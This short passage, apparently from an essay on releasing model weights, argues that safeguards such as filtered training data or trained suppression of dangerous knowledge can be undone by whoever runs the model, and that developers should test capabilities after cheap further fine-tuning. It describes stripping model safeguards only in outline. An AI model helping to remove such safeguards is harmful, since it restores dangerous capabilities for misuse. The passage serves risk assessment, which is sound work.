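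A released model can have neither for long, because whoever runs it controls the software around it. Its developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and perhaps also train the model to suppress such knowledge, but should assume that somebody will try to undo both. Before release, the developer therefore needs to test what the model can do after a determined user has spent a few hundred dollars training it further.
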